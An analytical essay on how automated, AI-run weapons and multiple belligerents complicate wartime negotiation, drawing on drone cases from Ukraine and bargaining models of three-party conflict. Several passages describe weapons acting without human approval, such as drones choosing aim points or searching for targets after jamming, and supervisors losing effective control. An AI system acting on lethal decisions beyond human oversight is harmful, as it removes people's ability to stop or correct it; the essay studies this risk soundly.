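# Diplomacy among many belligerents with automated, AI-run forces

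## Wartime negotiation, automated forces and the claim of intractability

Wartime diplomacy is negotiation between belligerents who are still fighting. A belligerent is a state or armed group that takes part in a war with its own forces and can accept or refuse terms for itself. An ally that could reject a peace deal and keep fighting therefore counts as a separate belligerent, while a militia that obeys a government does not. A growing share of the fighting is now done by automated forces, which are weapons, sensors, cyber tools and command software that carry out some decisions without waiting for a person. Analysts of military AI have worried since at least 2020 that these forces will make crises harder to control and wars harder to end. The strongest version of this worry is the claim that negotiation becomes close to intractable when several belligerents fight with forces that sense,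 decide and act faster than diplomats can consult.

### What belligerents negotiate about

Many wartime agreements are small. Belligerents exchange prisoners and the dead, open a road for aid, or promise not to attack a class of target. In July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion, Russia and Ukraine each signed an agreement with Turkey and the United Nations that let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports, while the war continued elsewhere. A ceasefire goes further by halting the fighting along a line or across a country, for hours or indefinitely, but it leaves the causes of the war unresolved. Final terms address those causes by setting out who holds which territory, who governs it, which forces stay, and who guarantees the arrangement.

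Belligerents can negotiate for a long time while still fighting. Armistice talks in the Korean War opened in July 1951, but the commanders did not sign until July 1953. The hardest issue to settle was the return of prisoners.

Governments have several reasons to negotiate while they are still fighting. A limited deal, such as a prisoner exchange, can serve both sides even when each still expects to win. Fighting changes what a side can demand, so a government may keep a channel open and wait until its position improves. After a failed offensive, both governments know something about their relative strength that neither would have believed from the other's negotiators. A side may also have less respectable motives for talking, such as splitting its enemies, pleasing a patron or resting its troops.

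Wartime negotiation assumes that someone on each side can increase or reduce the fighting to match the talks. An offer to hold fire in one sector is valuable only if the weapons there stop firing when the negotiators say they will.

### Automated forces and the place of the human

Analysts usually classify automation by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a supervisor can only stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops its actions. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes these three positions and gives the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once active, can select and engage a target without further intervention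 by a human operator.

For a negotiator, the level of human control matters because it determines how a force can carry out a ceasefire. Soldiers who approve each strike can honour it by withholding approval. Supervisors on the loop have to switch the system off. If nobody is in or on the loop, the order to stop has to reach the weapon before launch.

Human supervisors may also have less control in practice than on paper. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from a US policy group, describes the Aegis naval defence system and the Patriot air defence system as having engagement times of seconds, leaving supervisors only a few seconds to intervene. According to JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-linked centre for air power, long stable periods, monotony and fatigue also breed complacency, and operators drift towards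 whatever way of supervising takes the least thought. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, from a Washington think tank, attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Approval in advance has its own weakness, since it becomes a formality if the officer accepts every recommendation. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, discuss automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow a computer's output.

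### A grid of speed and substance

The loop positions do not describe how fast a system works. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, the US research institute, added speed in their 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They distinguished systems "autonomous at rest", which are software without a body, from systems "autonomous in motion", which are physical machines. They then made a grid by crossing that distinction with the decision cycle, which is the time a side needs to notice an event, decide and act on it. Some cycles run at machine speed, while others are slow enough for people to take part. The examples below come from the Sasakawa article's account of the grid.

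| | Machine-speed decisions | Human-paced decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A program that counters cyber or electronic attacks automatically | A command system that fuses sensor data and advises a commander |
| **Physical system** | An active protection system that intercepts anti-tank rockets as they approach a vehicle | A loitering munition that searches an area for a target and attacks it |

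People have the least room to intervene in the machine-speed software cell, because a defender who waits for a human decision loses. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article concludes that faster systems generally carry more risk of escalation (an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope), with exceptions. A missile defence system that fires only at incoming missiles is fast and fairly safe, though it could mistake an airliner for a threat. A cyber counterattack involves only software but can still escalate a war badly.

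The article classes loitering munitions as lower-risk because their slow decisions make it possible to keep a person in the loop. Of its classifications, this one has held up worst in the six years since. Jamming can cut the radio link to a slow weapon as easily as to a fast one, leaving no person to consult. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes the general point that severed communications are among the conditions that make autonomy most useful to a military, and that the human fail-safe is missing by design under those same conditions.

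### What belligerents field in late 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it describes a person choosing the target and software steering the weapon over the final stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports on a test of the Lupynis, a small Ukrainian attack drone that dozens of units already use. The pilot locked the drone onto a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Another Ukrainian drone, the Kolibri 10, works similarly, according to its maker's account in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Its software detects possible targets and frames them on the pilot's screen, the pilot confirms the attack, and the drone then homes in even if it loses contact.

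One Russian strike appears to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a small drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, near the front in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall beside it and killed three civilians. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that no person was steering it. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary of an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and the software on board then picked the exact aim point, probably propane tanks. The Russian drones had no antennas for remote control, which is weak evidence alone because a drone on a pre-programmed route doesn't need one either. Stronger evidence came from terrain images and code that Ukrainian specialists read from an unencrypted computer module. They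 judged that its makers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. American reporters saw Nvidia minicomputers inside two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in their photograph was its product.

The evidence is fairly good, but it rests on one newspaper's investigation and largely on the findings of one belligerent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack by a drone of this type. Dubow (2026) includes the same caveat in the text of *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, though not in the headline. The drone's autonomy was also narrower than the headline suggests, since people chose the petrol station and the software only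 chose what to hit there.

Later reports point to wider use of Russia's AI-equipped drones around Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* cites Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, as saying that some of these drones now work fully autonomously while others mix remote and automatic control, and that their target recognition produces many false positives. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that when jamming over Kyiv stops some drones from identifying their target, they search for one until their fuel runs out. His statement, reported in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, is a belligerent's account of its enemy's weapons.

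Ukraine makes a comparable claim about itself. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Times of London that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and that the system struck fuel stores and military equipment without killing any civilians. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET repeats this in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* without independent confirmation.

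In decision-support systems, software sorts information or proposes an action, and a person decides. Analysts often conflate these systems with autonomous weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, Ukraine used tools from the US company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry presented SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, anticipates Russian moves and drafts options for commanders; several units are testing it. Yurii Cherevashenko, a Ukrainian air force colonel, believes that AI helps Russia plan its successive waves of drones against Odesa. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports on both SPECTR and the Odesa claim, which it presents as Cherevashenko's own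 assessment.

In the Middle East, too, the best-known systems advise the people who order strikes. Israel's Lavender and Gospel use intercepted communications, drone footage and satellite images to recommend targets in Gaza. How closely people check these recommendations is disputed, and automation bias can make them check less carefully. Israel also uses automated defences that react faster than a person could, such as Trophy, which destroys munitions fired at armoured vehicles.

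Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces both use foreign-made drones to strike far behind the front. Public evidence suggests that crews either fly these drones by remote control or enter coordinates before launch, and no well-documented case in Sudan resembles the one in Zaporizhzhia.

The claim that diplomacy becomes intractable when many belligerents field largely automated forces is a forecast, because no war under way in late 2026 combines the two conditions. The war in Ukraine is the most automated, but it is fought mainly between two states. Sudan has more armed groups and outside patrons with a say in any settlement, and much less automation.

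### The claim in four premises

The argument for intractability has four parts:

1. Many parties make deals hard. Each additional belligerent brings its own demands and its own power to refuse.
2. Automated forces act faster than diplomats. Events on the battlefield can overtake an offer while its authors are still consulting.
3. The acts of automated forces are hard to read. An opponent may be unable to tell a deliberate order from a default setting or a malfunction.
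4. Promises about automated forces are hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but restraint that consists of a software setting leaves nothing to count.

No single work appears to set out all four together. The claim draws on research about bargaining in wars with many parties, studies of deterrence and military AI, and the arms control literature. Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, comes closest in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He describes a possible future in which combat moves too fast for people to respond, and asks, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" He does not tie the problem to the number of belligerents.

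Other sources address parts of the problem. The Belfer Center paper warns that relying too much on AI in decisions could cause unintended engagements and unpredictable escalation, leaving less room for timely diplomacy, but it gives this link one sentence and does not develop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises fears of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate before people can intervene. Drawing partly on a wargame, RAND judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. On verification, the Sasakawa article notes that many autonomous systems use civilian technology or exist only as algorithms, which makes arms control much harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The computer module from Zaporizhzhia is one example of such civilian technology. It costs a few hundred dollars,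 and Nvidia markets it to students and start-ups. Work on AI in diplomacy itself, such as Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* with its digital stand-ins for foreign leaders, has mostly developed separately from this research.

The premise about speed needs the most care. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that AI systems decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but many soldiers would recognise the pressure he describes, because a side that waits for people may lose to a side that does not. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is sceptical of war at machine speed, joking that it will always be ten years away.

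The evidence from 2026 supports each of them on a different timescale. Single engagements have sped up, but campaigns have not sped up in the same way. Beskrestnov puts the launch points of the Geran-5, a jet-powered Russian drone, about 400 kilometres from Kyiv, and Ukrainian intelligence gives its cruising speed as 450 to 600 kilometres an hour. The flight therefore takes 40 to 53 minutes, and people need more time before that to build, load and launch the drones. Even if software makes the decisions in the final seconds, a raid of this kind still begins with human orders that a government could withhold. Diplomacy would have much less time to work if automated forces also decided when and how far to retaliate, but no belligerent has publicly handed over that choice.

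### Three ways for a settlement to fail

"Intractable" can mean three things here. Suppose that three armed groups are fighting over a port and its customs revenue.

A war among several parties may have no stable settlement, meaning one that no set of parties could improve on for itself by returning to war. Suppose three groups are fighting over a port, and any two could together hold it against the third. If all three agree to equal shares, two of them can expel the other and take half each. The excluded group can then offer one of the pair more than half, and every later division can be upset in the same way. Changing what the parties stand to gain or lose might help, whereas faster messages would not. For example, an outside power could pay for peace, a patron could cut off supplies, or two groups could merge their delegations and bargain as one. Automation could make the problem worse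 for reasons unrelated to speed. If cheap autonomous drones let small groups hold out against large ones, more parties could refuse a settlement.

Negotiators may fail to find a deal in time even if one exists. Now suppose that no pair could hold the port and that some split would suit all three groups better than fighting on. Their delegates need ten days to take it to their commanders and return. On the sixth day, one group's air defences shoot down another's drone, automated launchers answer, and by evening the losses have changed what each group will accept. To gain time or need less of it, the groups could agree on a pause, keep open a crisis channel (a standing line of communication for emergencies), or set their systems to wait for a person before they retaliate.

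Or the parties may reach a deal that they cannot keep. The three groups sign, and each promises that its drones will not choose their own targets near the port. The promise concerns a software setting that the others cannot see, and each group would gain by breaking it when its rivals were unprepared. All of them know this, so none complies. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the parties know that one of them will later have reason to break it. The usual remedies are monitors, outside guarantees and terms that take effect in small, checkable steps.

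A remedy for one of these failures can be useless against another, or harmful. A thirty-day pause gives delegates time to consult, but it also gives every group time to stockpile drones and load new software, which makes the next promise harder to believe. An AI negotiator, a system that makes or answers offers on a party's behalf, might cut the ten days of consultation to an hour, but the groups might still have no stable way to divide the port. Proving that diplomats are slower than drones would therefore show only that a deal may come too late, not whether a stable deal exists or whether anyone would keep it.

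## Why more belligerents make a settlement harder

Few diplomats would dispute that a war among six parties is harder to settle than a war between two, but the reason is less obvious, because two-party wars also drag on. Political scientists usually start with two sides, where settlement is surprisingly likely in theory, and then ask what a third side changes.

### Two belligerents

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys part of what the two sides could have shared. Both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the fighting produces, because they would have kept the soldiers and money they lost. Explaining war between rational governments therefore requires identifying what kept them from that agreement.

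In the model, A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war causes losses of a to A and b to B. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means A's share must be below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if A's share is between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the combined losses from the war.

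If A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A's probability of winning a war (p) is 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then A can expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3. Both are therefore better off with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize and B the rest. If A grows stronger, this range moves in A's favour without getting narrower. If war becomes more destructive, the range gets wider.

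Fearon needs three assumptions for this, all of which he considers mild. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. The third is that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like.

One reason wars happen is private information: each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. If each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory, A demands at least 0.7 and B at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole territory. Talks may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its forces and resolve, so neither has much reason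 to believe the other. Another reason is the commitment problem, as with the promise about drones near the port.

Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because governments can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) shows that even when the prize is indivisible, there are settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, so the difficulty is another commitment problem.

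### A third belligerent

Suppose three belligerents dispute a prize worth 1. Any two of them can defeat the third and keep v, the value of the prize that remains after losses from fighting. A division is stable only if each pair's combined share is at least v. If the shares are x, y and z, then x + y, x + z and y + z must each be at least v. Adding these three conditions gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 3v. The shares sum to 1, so no stable division exists when v exceeds 2/3.

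The three groups fighting over a port are in this position if v = 0.8. Equal shares give each pair about 0.67, so A and B can gain by expelling C and taking 0.4 each. C can then offer B 0.45 and keep 0.35, and the counter-offers continue. Unequal shares are no better, because the two parties with the smallest shares together hold at most two thirds, so they can also gain by expelling the third.

All three belligerents in this example have accurate information, including the value of v, and all would lose from a war of everyone against everyone. A settlement is still hard to reach because, under any peace, some pair would profit from going to war.

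Destructive wars make settlement easier among three parties, as they do between two. If a pair could win only v = 0.6 of the prize by fighting, equal shares are stable, since each pair already holds two-thirds. But fighting must destroy at least a third of the prize before a stable division exists, whereas with two parties any loss from fighting opens a bargaining range.

The requirement gets stricter as the number of belligerents rises. Suppose there are an odd number n of parties, and any bare majority can defeat the rest and keep v, the share of the prize left after fighting. Under equal shares, a bare majority holds (n + 1)/(2n) of the prize, and no other division can give every majority more than that. A stable division therefore exists only if v is at or below (n + 1)/(2n). This threshold is 0.67 for three parties, 0.6 for five and 0.56 for nine, and it falls towards one half as n grows.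 With very many parties, fighting would have to destroy almost half the prize for any division to be stable.

The example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that alliances are certain to win and to hold together afterwards. The second is that one party can transfer any amount of its gains to another.

Relaxing the first assumption tends to make peace easier. If a pair wins only three times in four and suffers war losses of 0.1, then v is 0.65 and equal shares hold. Distrust between potential allies can also protect a peace. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A will seize B's 0.4 once C is gone, the alliance is worth 0.3 to B, which is less than the third it already has.

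The effect of relaxing the second assumption is harder to predict. If the prize is a single office or a holy site, C cannot win B over with a slightly better offer, and the chain of counter-offers may stop early. But the parties also cannot offer a loser the compensation that might have persuaded it to accept the deal.

When no stable division exists, some group always has a reason to break whatever the parties sign, but the fighting can still end. Alliances take time to arrange, and an exhausted party may not want to start another round for a gain of 0.07.

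Automated forces could raise or lower v. If they let a pair win with fewer losses, v rises and stable divisions disappear. If cheap drones let a weak party hold off two stronger ones, v falls, but the weak party also becomes able to refuse terms. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### War without secrecy or broken promises

The three-party example is a simple case of a general argument that adding parties can remove the bargaining range. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) makes this argument for disputes over policy, such as what should happen to Iran's nuclear programme. Every state in the model knows the others' strength, aims and costs and keeps its agreements, so Fearon's two main causes of war are absent.

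In Gallop's model, three states have different favourite policies, represented as points on a line. A rule selects the policy to propose, always picking one acceptable to all three if there is one. Gallop compares this rule to an unbiased mediator who cares only about avoiding war. Each state then accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others. If only two fight, the third decides whether to join. Stronger states are more likely to win, and the winner imposes its favourite policy.

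Gallop illustrates the mechanism with three equally strong states, L, M and R, whose favourite policies are at 0, 0.5 and 1. Fighting lowers L's payoff by 0.125, M's by 0.5 and R's by 0.1, whoever wins. If nobody else joins in, L would rather attack M than accept any policy above 0.375, and R would rather attack L than accept any policy below 0.4, so no policy satisfies both.

This gap could not open with only two parties, because both would compare the offer with the same war, whereas L and R compare it with different wars. L can choose to fight a moderate neighbour, which limits how bad the outcome can be for L, so L demands more from everyone. For a settlement to hold, each party must find it at least as good as attacking any of its possible targets. That makes two conditions with two parties and six with three, since each of the three has two possible targets.

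A third party can also keep the peace. In the same case, R is willing to join a war between L and M. L therefore expects a three-way war and will accept any policy up to 0.625, so everything between 0.4 and 0.625 becomes a possible settlement. Gallop sees this kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China expects the United States to intervene. Deterrence can fail, however. If M is three times as strong as each of the others, M wants a policy of 0.1 (close to L's favourite), and war lowers L's payoff by 0.1, then L accepts nothing above 0.36 even when it expects R to join. R still demands 0.4, so all three may go to war.

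Gallop ran the model on 6,888,000 combinations of strength, cost and preference, and 75,051 of them, about 1.1%, ended in war. That share depends on the values chosen for the simulation, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes turn violent. It does suggest that three-party bargaining usually works even when success is not guaranteed. War became more common as the states' favourite policies moved further apart.

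Gallop also cites data on real disputes between states. Those with more than two participants became wars with a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for those with exactly two. Much of this difference could be reverse causation, because a crisis heading for war gives other states a reason to get involved.

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) treats war itself as a costly form of bargaining and shows that two fully informed states can also fight, even though agreements exist that would leave both better off. In Gallop's model, adding a third party can mean that no such agreement exists.

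Ray's *Multiple Threats to Peace* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about conflict within a society. Any group with a common marker, such as class, region, religion or ethnicity, may revolt against everyone else. Ray assumes that information is complete and that society can credibly promise any group any payment. For each possible revolt, there is a division of resources that would prevent it. But a government needs one division that prevents all of them at once, and with enough different groups there may be none.

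The argument depends on small groups being effective for their size. When the prize is divisible, such as oil revenue, each member of a small group gains more from winning and so puts in more effort. In a simple version, the burden of effort rises with its square and fighting leaves the prize intact. Ray's formulas then give a group with a fifth of the population one chance in three of winning if it revolts. After subtracting the burden of effort, the revolt is worth about 0.22 of the prize to the group, while an equal share is worth 0.20. Five such groups would together need 1.11 times the prize to stay at peace. With three equal groups, a revolt would be worth about 0.29 to each, less than the 0.33 each gets from peace. With four, revolt and peace would be worth the same.

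Ray's result reverses for public goods. Every member of a group enjoys these however large the group is, so a small group has no extra gain per person to fight for. If the rest of society also counts as a group, some peaceful arrangement always exists, provided the losers will accept compensation. When the dispute is over a state religion, the losers may refuse any compensation, and Ray expects lasting conflict in that case too.

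Ray and Gallop disagree less about divisible prizes than they seem to, at least for groups of equal size. Gallop states in a note that three players bargaining over a divisible good can always find a peaceful split. (The printed sentence has the players preferring war, but the comparison with Ray that follows makes sense only if they prefer peace.) Ray's difficulty with equal shares appears only when there are more than four equal-sized groups. The models also differ in who can attack whom and in how effort turns into victory. Neither model supports a rule that wars over money are easier to settle than wars over principle, or the reverse.

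### Counting channels and coalitions

Even if a stable settlement exists, the parties still have to find it, and the number of things to check grows quickly with the number of parties. With n parties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. There are also n(n − 1) possible attacks by one party on another, and a settlement has to be better for each potential attacker than attacking. Finally, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more parties, including the coalition of everyone.

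| Belligerents | Bilateral channels | Possible attacks by one party on another | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 57 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 1,013 |

Six parties have 15 bilateral channels and 57 possible coalitions. Each additional party roughly doubles the number of coalitions, while the number of channels grows more slowly.

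These counts are upper limits, because many coalitions are politically impossible, others are too weak to matter, and a mediator can put all six delegations in one building. It is harder to learn what each coalition could win and whether its members would stick together than to list all 57, which a computer could do instantly. The parties also have reasons to hide this information.

Each pair's dispute can also affect the others. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* extends the two-party model to a central state with an enemy on each side. Private information about one enemy can cause war on both fronts, even if the central state and the other enemy know everything relevant about each other. If the central state looks likely to win in the east, its western neighbour may attack before it can turn west. A battle in the east could therefore undo a western settlement, even one that had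 resolved the issues between those two states.

### Evidence from civil wars

The best statistical evidence comes from civil wars, and most of it is from one political scientist, David Cunningham. His *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) counted veto players, the parties that could keep a war going by themselves if they rejected the terms. He gave four reasons why having more of them should make a war longer: fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, each party knows less about the others, alliances shift during the talks, and each party has an incentive to hold out because the last one to sign can ask for the most.

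He tested this with monthly data on the parties to civil wars and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and how long the wars lasted. Knowt's *Study Notes on Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, an anonymous student summary of the article, describes some of the data and method. Of 288 internal armed conflicts since the Second World War, 90 had more than two participants. To count as a veto player, a party needed its own aims, enough unity to act as one, and the ability to fight on alone. He used logit regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a war ends in a given month.

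Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace*, reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. If, for example, one in ten wars with two veto players lasted thirteen years, nearly four in ten wars with four would. Wars with four veto players do not necessarily last four times as long.

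The chapter is from the book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, whose own tests again found that wars lasted substantially longer when there were more veto players. The tests also gave some support to the idea that wars last longer when veto players are stronger or have extreme aims. Individual veto players fought longer when others were present.

Two doubts remain about cause and effect. A long war has more time to split rebel movements and draw in neighbours, so long wars may also produce veto players. Monthly data reduce this problem because they record who was fighting at each point, but they do not eliminate it. The measure also counts only parties that could fight on alone, so it partly selects groups that would have lasted a long time in any war.

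A rival account focuses on the strength of rebel groups instead of their number. In *It Takes Two*, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) studied each pair of government and rebel group separately. They argued that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions, while weak rebels who can survive in remote areas produce long wars, and they found support for many of their expectations. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger veto players lengthen wars, but the two studies may be measuring different things. A group that is hard to dislodge can block a deal even if it is too weak to force one by threatening the capital.

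Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) supports the broader premise. It used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. None of these studies isolates the three-party mechanism, in which every division of the stakes leaves some pair able to gain from war. They show that wars are longer or more frequent when there are more parties or the parties are more divided, and several mechanisms could be at work together.

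### Blocs, separate peaces and outsiders

Bargaining depends on the number of independent vetoes rather than the number of armed parties. Two groups that want the same thing and act together have one veto between them. Gallop finds that when allies fight much better together than apart, a peaceful settlement always exists in the three-party model, as it does in the two-party one. Ray's argument also fails if all of a society's divisions coincide, so that the poor, the northerners and the religious minority are the same people.

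A bloc helps only if its members refuse separate deals. In the port example, B and C could merge their delegations and demand 0.8, leaving A with 0.2. But A can offer C 0.45 to leave the bloc, and the original problem returns. Alliances try to prevent this by getting their members to commit to staying. In January 1942, the governments fighting the Axis powers promised one another not to make a separate armistice or peace.

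That bloc reduced the number of parties without producing a negotiated peace. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender and made no serious offers. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, attributes this largely to their belief that no deal with Hitler would be enforceable, and having fewer parties did not change that belief.

Separate peaces remove parties from a war one at a time. This can work, though slowly, as it did in Burundi, but it can also make the remaining war worse. When Russia left the First World War in March 1918, Germany moved divisions west and attacked there the same month.

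Burundi's civil war began in 1993, and peace talks opened in Arusha, Tanzania, in 1998. In August 2000 the government and many political parties signed an agreement, but the two main rebel forces stayed out. The larger one, the CNDD-FDD, made its own deal in 2003 and won the elections two years later. The other, the FNL, signed a ceasefire in 2006, resumed fighting in 2008 and became a political party only in 2009. Cunningham treats the case as typical of wars with many veto players. The fighting lasted years before talks began, and the talks went on for about a decade before every significant rebel group had left the war. Each deal left the remaining rebels with fewer potential allies and a stronger government to fight.

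Cunningham contrasts this with neighbouring Rwanda, where the two combatants began negotiating early, learned their relative strength from the fighting and signed an agreement in 1993. The genocide began the following April. Having only two parties made an agreement easier to reach, but it didn't make the agreement safe. Burundi's slow process did better in that respect.

Trading across issues can also help belligerents settle. A group that cares most about the port and a group that cares most about seats in parliament can both gain from a deal that covers both issues, as Fearon suggests in his discussion of linkage. But a wider agenda also gives potential allies more to trade with each other, which can make it more worthwhile to join forces against a third party. Gallop reports that war remains possible when states bargain over two policies instead of one.

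What outside mediators bring matters more than how fair they are. In Gallop's model, the proposal already comes from something like a perfect mediator, so better proposals cannot help where no acceptable policy exists. An outsider can make a settlement acceptable by adding money. In the port example with v = 0.8, a donor who pays the parties 0.2 for as long as the peace lasts raises the total value of peace to 1.2. Equal shares are then 0.4 each, so every pair already holds 0.8 and gains nothing by attacking. The donor has to be willing to keep paying, and to stop if anyone returns to war.

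Many foreign states intervene in civil wars with aims of their own. In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) used data on the goals of foreign states in every civil war intervention since the Second World War. States that intervened with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, and the effect was much larger than that of intervention in general. Such a state becomes one more party that has to approve the settlement. It also suffers less from the fighting than local groups do and expects to gain less from a deal, so it has less reason to settle quickly.

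Several outside states with different aims intervened in Syria's civil war. Russia and Iran fought for the government, while Turkey and the United States backed different opponents of it and disagreed about the Kurdish-led forces in the north-east. The Islamic State refused to negotiate. Rounds of talks in Geneva from 2012 onwards failed to produce a settlement, partly because the opposition delegates could not speak for many of the people fighting. A post on the University of Oxford's politics blog, written with data up to 2013, predicted that the war would last for many years and that international efforts to end it would probably fail. It also said that the share of civil wars with more than two combatants seemed to be rising, although the number of internal conflicts had fallen from 50 in 1992 to 33 in 2013.

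The prediction about Syria was right. Bashar al-Assad's government fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024, without a negotiated settlement. The number of parties was one obstacle to a settlement, but another was that Assad's opponents had little reason to believe he would share power after they disarmed. That would have been a serious problem even with only one rebel group.

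## When fighting moves faster than diplomats

Diplomats have always been slower than armies at some moments of a war, but how much slower matters. One way to measure the gap is to divide the time between a government sending an offer and receiving the answer by the length of a military decision cycle. If the answer takes six hours and the forces complete a cycle every minute, 360 cycles pass before it arrives. If delegates need ten days, as in the port example, 14,400 cycles pass.

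Extra belligerents slow diplomacy relative to the fighting, because a government that makes an offer to all of them has to wait for the slowest reply. Suppose each government independently has an 80% chance of answering within six hours. With five counterparts, the chance that all of them answer in that time is about one in three.

### When the ratio matters

A high ratio is often harmless. Trophy, the Israeli system that protects vehicles, could destroy several rockets during one phone call without hurting any negotiation, because intercepting a rocket doesn't change what the two sides want from each other. The mismatch causes trouble only when the fast acts happen without a person's approval, are hard to reverse and carry political weight. Automatic jamming needs no approval, but the radios work again once an operator switches the jammer off. A strike on an enemy's leadership is irreversible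 and political, but if a minister has to approve it, the relevant cycle is the minister's decision, which may take a day.

Even slow acts can obstruct diplomacy if they are irreversible. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots. From the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York. In that time, two governments could complete six exchanges of six hours each and agree to end the war, but if nobody could recall the torpedo, it would still arrive.

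Officials also need time to find out what happened before they can answer an enemy. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Paul Scharre, recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The first failures and the automatic responses to them took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A foreign minister needs the same kind of inquiry to tell an enemy whether a strike was deliberate, but has less access to the evidence than the plant's operators had.

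### A reaction model for several states

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, wrote equations for arms races in which each state arms in response to its rival, holds back because of the cost, and adds a constant amount out of grievance. A stripped-down version shows how the number of belligerents could affect an exchange of automated fire. It drops cost and grievance. In every cycle, each of n states answers with a fraction k of what all the others did in the cycle before:

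next action of one state = k × (sum of the other states' last actions)

Each action draws replies from the n − 1 other states, so the total is multiplied by k(n − 1) each cycle. The total grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1.

| States | Change per cycle when k = 0.4 | Total in cycle 30, starting from 1 | Value of k above which the exchange grows |
|---|---|---|---|
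| 2 | × 0.4 | almost nothing | 1 |
| 3 | × 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 4 | × 1.2 | 237 | 0.33 |
| 5 | × 1.6 | 1.3 million | 0.25 |

If each state answers with 40% of what the others did combined, escalation stays limited between two or three states. When a drone hits the wrong target, the replies fade away. Among four states, the same mistake grows about 237-fold in 30 cycles. The length of a cycle doesn't change that growth, but it determines how long diplomats have to intervene. They have a month if a cycle takes a day, and half an hour if it takes a minute.

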